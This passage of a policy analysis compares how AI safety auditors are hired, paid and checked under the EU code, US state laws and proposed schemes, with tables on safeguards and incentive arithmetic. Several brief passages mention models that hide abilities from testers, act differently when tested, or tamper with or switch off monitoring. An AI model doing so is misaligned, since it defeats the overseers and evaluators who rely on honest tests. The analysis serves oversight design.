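The European Commission published its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

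The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Before releasing one, a developer must normally have independent external evaluators test it, in addition to its own tests. The developer may skip outside testing only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A developer that finds no evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

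The European code counts evaluators as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and the developer does not control their conclusions. SB 813 uses very similar words but leaves out financial dependence, and instead requires that financial relationships not affect an IVO's judgement. The code's test looks stricter, but it doesn't specify how large a fee makes an evaluator financially dependent.

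Several of the code's other terms resemble the AEF-1 standard. Developers must give evaluators enough access, information and time, and may not store or analyse evaluators' test inputs without their permission. After release, developers must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model.

The developer must then send the Commission's AI Office a report that includes any available reports by the outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality agreements, and explains why the developer chose those evaluators. A developer that used none must show that one of the exceptions applied. European regulators may therefore learn more than Illinois regulators about why a developer chose its evaluators, but the public may not, because the code requires developers to publish at most a summary of this report.

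Evaluators under the European code test what a model can do, while auditors in Illinois check whether the company kept its promises. A developer that operates in both places may need to hire for both jobs.

### Proposals in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals on frontier AI from members of Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

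The proposals differ mainly in how much the government would control. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

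Government evaluators would not depend on a developer's fees, and the developer could not replace them with a friendlier firm. But the evaluators would work alongside its staff, as METR's employees did at Anthropic, and might hope for jobs there. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress doesn't pass the proposals before its term ends in early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

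None of the three would override stronger state laws. Illinois will let developers follow a federal law instead of its own if that law meets several conditions, including a requirement for independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones. The Illinois agency might therefore have to decide whether a government evaluator counts as an independent third party, a term the act does not define.

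### The texts compared

The table compares the state laws and the European code with the nine safeguards and has an extra row for fees that depend on the result. It leaves out the unfinished federal proposals, as well as the Virginia study and the White House accord, which contain no rules on auditors' conflicts of interest.

| Safeguard | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | EU code of practice |
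|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside appointment | No; the developer hires the auditor | No | No; the state recognises IVOs but does not assign them | No; the developer appoints the evaluator |
| Central payment pool | No | No | No | No |
| Back-checks | No | No; auditors keep their evidence for ten years | No | No |
| Rotation | No | No | No | No |
| Bans on side services | None by name; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Auditors may not evaluate their own work | None by name; IVOs must manage conflicts | None by name; no financial dependence |
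| Cooling-off periods | No | 12 months for some former staff of the auditee; job talks barred during the audit | No | No |
| Disclosure | The report lists conflicts; the developer publishes a redacted copy | The state publishes details of auditors, not their reports | IVOs report relevant changes in funding every year | The developer explains its choice of evaluator to the AI Office |
| Liability | Civil penalties for developers | No new right to sue; removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | None for breaking a standard alone; an audit is relevant evidence in court | None for evaluators |
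| Public inspection of assessors | No | Investigations after complaints | Procedures for suspending or removing IVOs | No |
| Fee may not depend on the result | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |

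## Which safeguards carry over to AI auditors

Legislators could add outside appointment of auditors, auditor rotation or back-checks to the AI laws of 2026, but researchers have tested these safeguards only in markets that differ from AI auditing in important ways.

The Gujarat trial covered 473 plants, while only six developers signed the White House accord. Auditors are scarce too. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the organisations specialising in testing frontier models for safety had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. The developer controls access to its models and staff, and much of the evidence stays secret. Models also change so fast that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. AI auditing also has no early outcome like a default or a pollution reading.

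For some questions, back-checks could work even better for AI than they did in Gujarat. The factory emissions that the first team measured are gone by the time a second team arrives, but an AI developer can keep an exact copy of a model for the second team to test.

### What a second team can repeat

A back-check works only for questions with a definite answer. The table sorts some common audit questions by whether a second team could answer them again.

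| Question | Can a second team repeat the test? | What the repeat needs |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model break into a test network? | Yes | A stored copy of the model, with the same tools and computing budget |
| Do the safeguards stop a user from getting help with a biological weapon? | Yes, though testers differ in skill | The safeguards as released, and new testers |
| Did the developer run its own tests as it described? | Yes | The developer's test code and logs |
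| Is the public using the model that the auditor tested? | Yes | Automated comparisons after release |
| Does the model deceive testers or hide its abilities? | Partly | Several methods, since a model may behave differently when it detects a test |
| Does the company follow its own safety rules? | Partly | Original records and new interviews, though staff may have rehearsed their answers |
| Do the controls make a catastrophe unlikely enough? | No | A second opinion is possible, but there is no measurement to compare it with |

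Even the repeatable tests need preparation. A model can give different answers to the same question, so both teams have to run each test many times and compare success rates. The developer must store the model's filters and settings along with the model, because a change to any of them can alter the result. The developer also shouldn't see either team's questions, since it could train its next model on them. The first auditor mustn't know which tests the second team will repeat, or it could skew the results of only the tests that won't be repeated.

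Auditors increasingly use AI models to run their tests, so two teams can make the same mistake because their models are similar. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that independence should cover an auditor's technology as well as who controls the auditor. Suppose each of two teams misses 30% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 9% of faults will get past both. If they rely on similar models and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 19.5% under Ghanem and Al-Bander's formula. At that correlation, any number of such auditors would provide no more information than two independent ones. Using a different supplier's model may not be enough to prevent this. The paper cites research in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes.

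Shared technology matters less for catching invented results, because an auditor is unlikely to guess the result of a test it never ran.

Whether a developer's controls are good enough is a judgement that a second measurement cannot check. Two panels could review the same evidence separately, and disagreement between them would warn readers that the judgement is uncertain. Readers could conclude less from agreement, because experts in a small field may share the same mistake. Auditors could make the judgement easier to check by breaking it into testable claims, such as that a monitoring system catches 95% of attempts to switch it off.

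Public inspection has one of the better records among company-auditing reforms, and it can expose a bad audit without a catastrophe. Inspectors of AI auditors would need the right to see unredacted reports and the evidence behind them, which the Illinois law doesn't give the state. They should also repeat some tests instead of only reading files. Staffing would be the main obstacle, since an inspectorate would compete with auditors and developers for the same few hundred people. In such a small field, friends could also easily leak inspection plans to one another, as staff did in the KPMG case.

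### Rules on money, jobs and disclosure

A limit on the share of income from one client would exclude nearly every specialist AI auditor. To stay below the 15% threshold in the accountants' ethics code, an auditor needs at least seven clients paying equal fees, but only six companies signed the White House accord. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher limit. They also note that an auditor could reduce its dependence by serving smaller AI companies or doing other kinds of work. That would favour large general firms, some of which have their own commercial ties to developers.

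A ban on side services would have to cover more than consulting, or it would miss ties like Accenture's partnership with Anthropic. A better rule would count all income that depends on the developer, along with any free credits. Separating the consulting arm from the auditors is unlikely to be enough, since Indian rating agencies made this separation and still rated their consulting clients more generously.

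Rotating audit firms would have major drawbacks. Italian audit firms did weaker work in their first three years with a client, a period in which an AI developer may replace its models several times. If only three firms are qualified, each developer would return to its first auditor at the third change, and all three firms would know its secrets. Changing the lead evaluator within a firm would have smaller drawbacks. The new lead could begin by re-running a sample of the predecessor's tests, to make use of the main benefit that researchers found when Chinese audit partners changed.

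On job moves, the evidence on rating analysts favours a narrow rule about the company that hires the evaluator. A broad ban would also remove too many people from a small field. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, lists 18 writers and advisers. By publication, one had moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, one to California's emergency services office, and two to Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety work. These moves need not be improper, but they show how often people in this field move between organisations with different interests.

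Brundage and colleagues would let people who recently worked for a developer join its audit as subcontractors on narrow technical questions, but not lead it. When an evaluator leaves to join a developer, a colleague could re-check the evaluator's findings on that developer. Shares are harder to handle because former employees of private companies often can't sell theirs quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose any they own.

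Disclosing conflicts of interest backfired in some laboratory experiments, and it could backfire in AI auditing because an auditor's accuracy often stays hidden. A public register of audits would be more useful. If a developer had to list each audit when it began, readers could ask what happened to any that never produced a report. That would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable opinion.

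Liability is the riskiest safeguard to copy unchanged. AI auditors could refuse to accept it, as rating agencies did under the Dodd-Frank Act, and few others could do the work. Those who accepted it might protect themselves by warning about every conceivable danger. Damages after a catastrophe would exceed what an auditor could pay. It would be more practical to make auditors liable for inventing or hiding results, but not for careful forecasts that prove wrong.

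### Auditors whom developers hire

The best argument for letting developers keep hiring their own auditors is that audits can begin immediately. Developers may also give more access to auditors they have chosen. To make such audits more trustworthy, Brundage and colleagues propose professional rules, accreditation and four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show readers how much an auditor could check.

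| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system from outside, plus some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Key systems in more depth, internal records, staff in several departments | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas it didn't sample | $1 million or more |
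| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their inner workings, and any process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing, with short-notice inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

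Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible when they wrote, but they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 if investment began soon.

The levels would make it harder for a developer to present a three-week test of one model as approval of the whole company. But they measure only how thorough an audit is, and a thorough auditor can still soften its report, as PwC did for its bank client.

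The rules on money become stricter at higher levels. An AAL-1 auditor need only make standard disclosures of conflicts. AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods and more varied sources of income, and AAL-3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay. Developers can therefore still pay their auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2, the levels where auditors have to trust them most. Brundage and colleagues saw this danger and wanted progress towards other ways of paying by the end of 2026, but they didn't recommend a particular one because there was so little evidence.

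### Licensed verifiers who compete

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments decide what results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch later. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. They couldn't compete by being lenient, because the government would audit their results and could take away their licences. (Clark works for Anthropic, which would be one of the customers.)

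The proposal's main attraction is that it could bring in money and talent. Hadfield and Clark point out that companies invest billions in making AI more capable and very little in tools to govern it, and a compulsory market would give investors a reason to fund those tools. Similarly, according to an article in Fortune (2026), the FRONTIER Act would turn verification into a field of its own. As introduced in July 2026, that bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. Connecticut has passed a law allowing a state department to approve up to five IVOs in a pilot scheme.

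Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would shop for a lenient verifier, as bond issuers shopped for ratings. A government could prevent this only if it had enough expertise to check the verifiers' judgments, in which case it would have less need for them.

In New York's emissions testing, which resembles a regulatory market, garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars, which supports Weil. Hadfield and Clark could reply that the state should have measured the exhaust itself and closed the worst garages. A government could similarly judge verifiers of self-driving cars, one of their examples, by counting accidents, but it can't judge an AI verifier by counting biological attacks. For such risks, Hadfield and Clark suggest that an expert group assess whether a verifier's work justifies high confidence in a model's safety, so the government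 would again be judging methods instead of results.

A government team could instead try to break the safeguards of models that a verifier had cleared. This form of back-check would probably take fewer people than auditing every developer.

With so few AI developers to check, competition also makes verifiers more dependent on each client. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments might limit each private regulator's market share to keep several in business. If there were six developers of equal size and each regulator could serve at most two, every regulator would get at least half of its income in that market from one client.

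### Insurers who pay for mistakes

An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk pays the claims, and one that overestimates it may lose the customer. Weil therefore wants developers to carry compulsory liability insurance, with insurers assessing the risk themselves or hiring auditors to do it. As a precedent, he cites Underwriters Laboratories, a testing body that began in 1894 with backing from American fire insurers, who paid when faulty wiring burned buildings down. The Institute for Law and AI, where Weil is a fellow, has published a similar argument. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, so an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood gains more from fireproofing than any one owner.

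Unlike the others, this proposal directly gives the payer a reason to want the truth. Claims would also provide some of the early outcomes that AI auditing lacks, at least for fairly common harms such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems.

The incentive is weakest for catastrophes. Suppose that an insurer has $10 billion, and that a disaster with a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to lose only $1 million, because it can't pay out more than it has. Weil accepts that for extreme risks an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He argues that many precautions, such as better containment during tests, reduce both ordinary losses and catastrophic ones. That seems right for security failures, but a model that hides its abilities from testers might cause no claims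 before it causes a disaster.

Insurers also have conflicts of interest. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites evidence that some insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to avoid liability by complying superficially or hiding information. An insurer wants to know the truth about its customer, but it may lose money if a potential plaintiff also finds out. Insurers may also welcome lenient assessments that reduce the capital they must hold, as critics say American life insurers have done with private credit ratings. Weil proposes requiring insurers to disclose their risk assessments and holding them liable for false ones.

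Many insurers may not want to cover AI risks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has concluded that current AI tests "are not fit" for underwriting, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers often can't see which models a customer uses or whether its controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify such things. Insurers would therefore need reliable AI auditors before they could price the risk well.

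Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks ordinary insurers are unlikely to solve the problem without government help. He favours a mandate that leads to one specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) describes how such a mutual could enforce standards and have developers review one another's incidents. Each developer would want its rivals to be careful because it would help pay for their accidents, but all of them would save money if the standards were cheap to meet. American audit firms reviewed one another under a similar system until Congress ended it in 2002. Those firms didn't have to pay for one another's failures, so a mutual might do better.

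### Government evaluators

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared audits in nine high-risk settings, including aviation and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where failures could be severe, information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that governments take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could do most other audits, including those of a company's governance and security, under public supervision.

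A developer can't dismiss a public evaluator, and staff with security clearances could see evidence that a private auditor couldn't. However, Stein and colleagues studied how governments divide up the work but didn't measure which arrangements produce better audits. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, and that its American counterpart has much less. Hadfield and Clark doubt that public employees would have the incentives or support to invent the new testing tools that AI needs.

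A government that is trying to attract AI companies, or uses their models in its armed forces, may not welcome a finding that delays a release. Ministers would have a harder time influencing an evaluation body with a fixed budget and a legal right to publish its findings. The body would also need the power to act quickly on what it finds, since extra inspections alone did little in Gujarat.

### A shared fund

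After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. Koivula and Tlaie want AI developers to do something similar before a disaster. Each developer would pay perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, which would be roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose, pay and rotate the assessors.

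Of the five proposals, this is the closest to what worked in Gujarat, although that trial can't show how much the central pool contributed. The fund would be easy to weaken because the plan is voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money, but its members are the developers, and any of them could stop paying after a harsh report. A levy set by law would prevent this. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* also warns that voluntary schemes can reduce political support for binding rules. (Fathom campaigns for licensed verifiers, so it has a rival plan to promote.)

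A developer could also undermine the fund by offering only its safest model for audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed schemes can miss the most important risks, and suggests that New York City's law on hiring software was too narrow to change employers' behavior. The fund or its auditors should therefore choose what to examine, including models a developer uses only internally. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should assume the worst, as financial auditors may do when a client withholds evidence.

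### One scheme in numbers

The following example uses invented numbers. Six developers each pay a levy of $4 million a year into a pool. The pool's managers randomly assign three developers to each of two accredited audit firms and pay the firms $3 million per audit. A public institute that does none of the original audits repeats a random quarter of the tests for $4.5 million in total. The remaining $1.5 million covers the cost of running the pool.

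If developers still chose their auditors, repeating some audits might not be enough to deter shaded results. For example, an auditor might have three equal clients, each worth $2 million to it in future profit. If a quarter of audits are repeated and a repeat catches a shaded result 60% of the time, an auditor who shades one result has a 15% chance of exposure. By the deterrence condition, it will shade the result to keep the client unless exposure would cost it more than about $13.3 million. Losing all three clients would cost it only $6 million, so a regulator would have to add a fine of more than about $7.3 million, which a small auditor might be unable to pay.

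With the pool, a developer can no longer take its next audit elsewhere, but it can still offer the auditor consulting work or jobs. If the prospect of these is worth $500,000 to the auditor, the loss needed to deter shading falls to about $3.3 million, less than the $6 million the auditor would lose if it lost its accreditation. The table assumes a 1% chance of exposure without repeats.

| Arrangement | Gain from shading one result | Chance of exposure | Loss needed to deter it | Is $6 million enough? |
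|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses, no repeats | $2 million | 1% | $200 million | No |
| Developer chooses, random quarter repeated | $2 million | 15% | $13.3 million | No |
| Pool assigns, no repeats | $0.5 million | 1% | $50 million | No |
| Pool assigns, random quarter repeated | $0.5 million | 15% | $3.3 million | Yes |
| Developer chooses, every decisive test repeated | $2 million | 60% | $3.3 million | Yes |

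With these numbers, the pool and the random repeats work only when used together, much as Duflo and colleagues argued about the parts of the Gujarat scheme. Other numbers could change this result. For example, the combination would fail if the consulting work and jobs that auditors hope to get were worth $1 million.

The last row suggests that the institute should repeat every test that decides whether a model can be released and sample the rest. Random repeats have about a 48% chance of catching at least one of four shaded results, but if an auditor shades only the decisive one, the chance is still 15%. This approach might be enough even if developers still chose their auditors, but only for questions that a test can settle. Where an auditor has to judge whether controls are adequate, the chance of exposure stays close to the 1% in the table. In those cases, taking the choice of auditor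 away from developers would at least give auditors less reason to please them.

A mismatch between two results also doesn't prove that anybody shaded one. Suppose each firm runs 20 tests a year at each of its three developers, and the institute repeats 15 of the 60. If honest results fail to match 10% of the time, an honest firm would average 1.5 mismatches a year. Shading two results would raise that average by only about 0.3, so the pool's managers couldn't fairly withdraw a firm's accreditation for its mismatches alone. They would need complete records of each test so investigators could find out why two results differed.

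Each firm would also depend on the pool for all of its income from these audits, rather than on each developer for a third. If the developers controlled the pool's board, they could still jointly pressure auditors, for example by tightening the accreditation rules against a firm that had criticised several of them. A board of officials who wanted stricter regulation could pressure auditors to exaggerate the risks.
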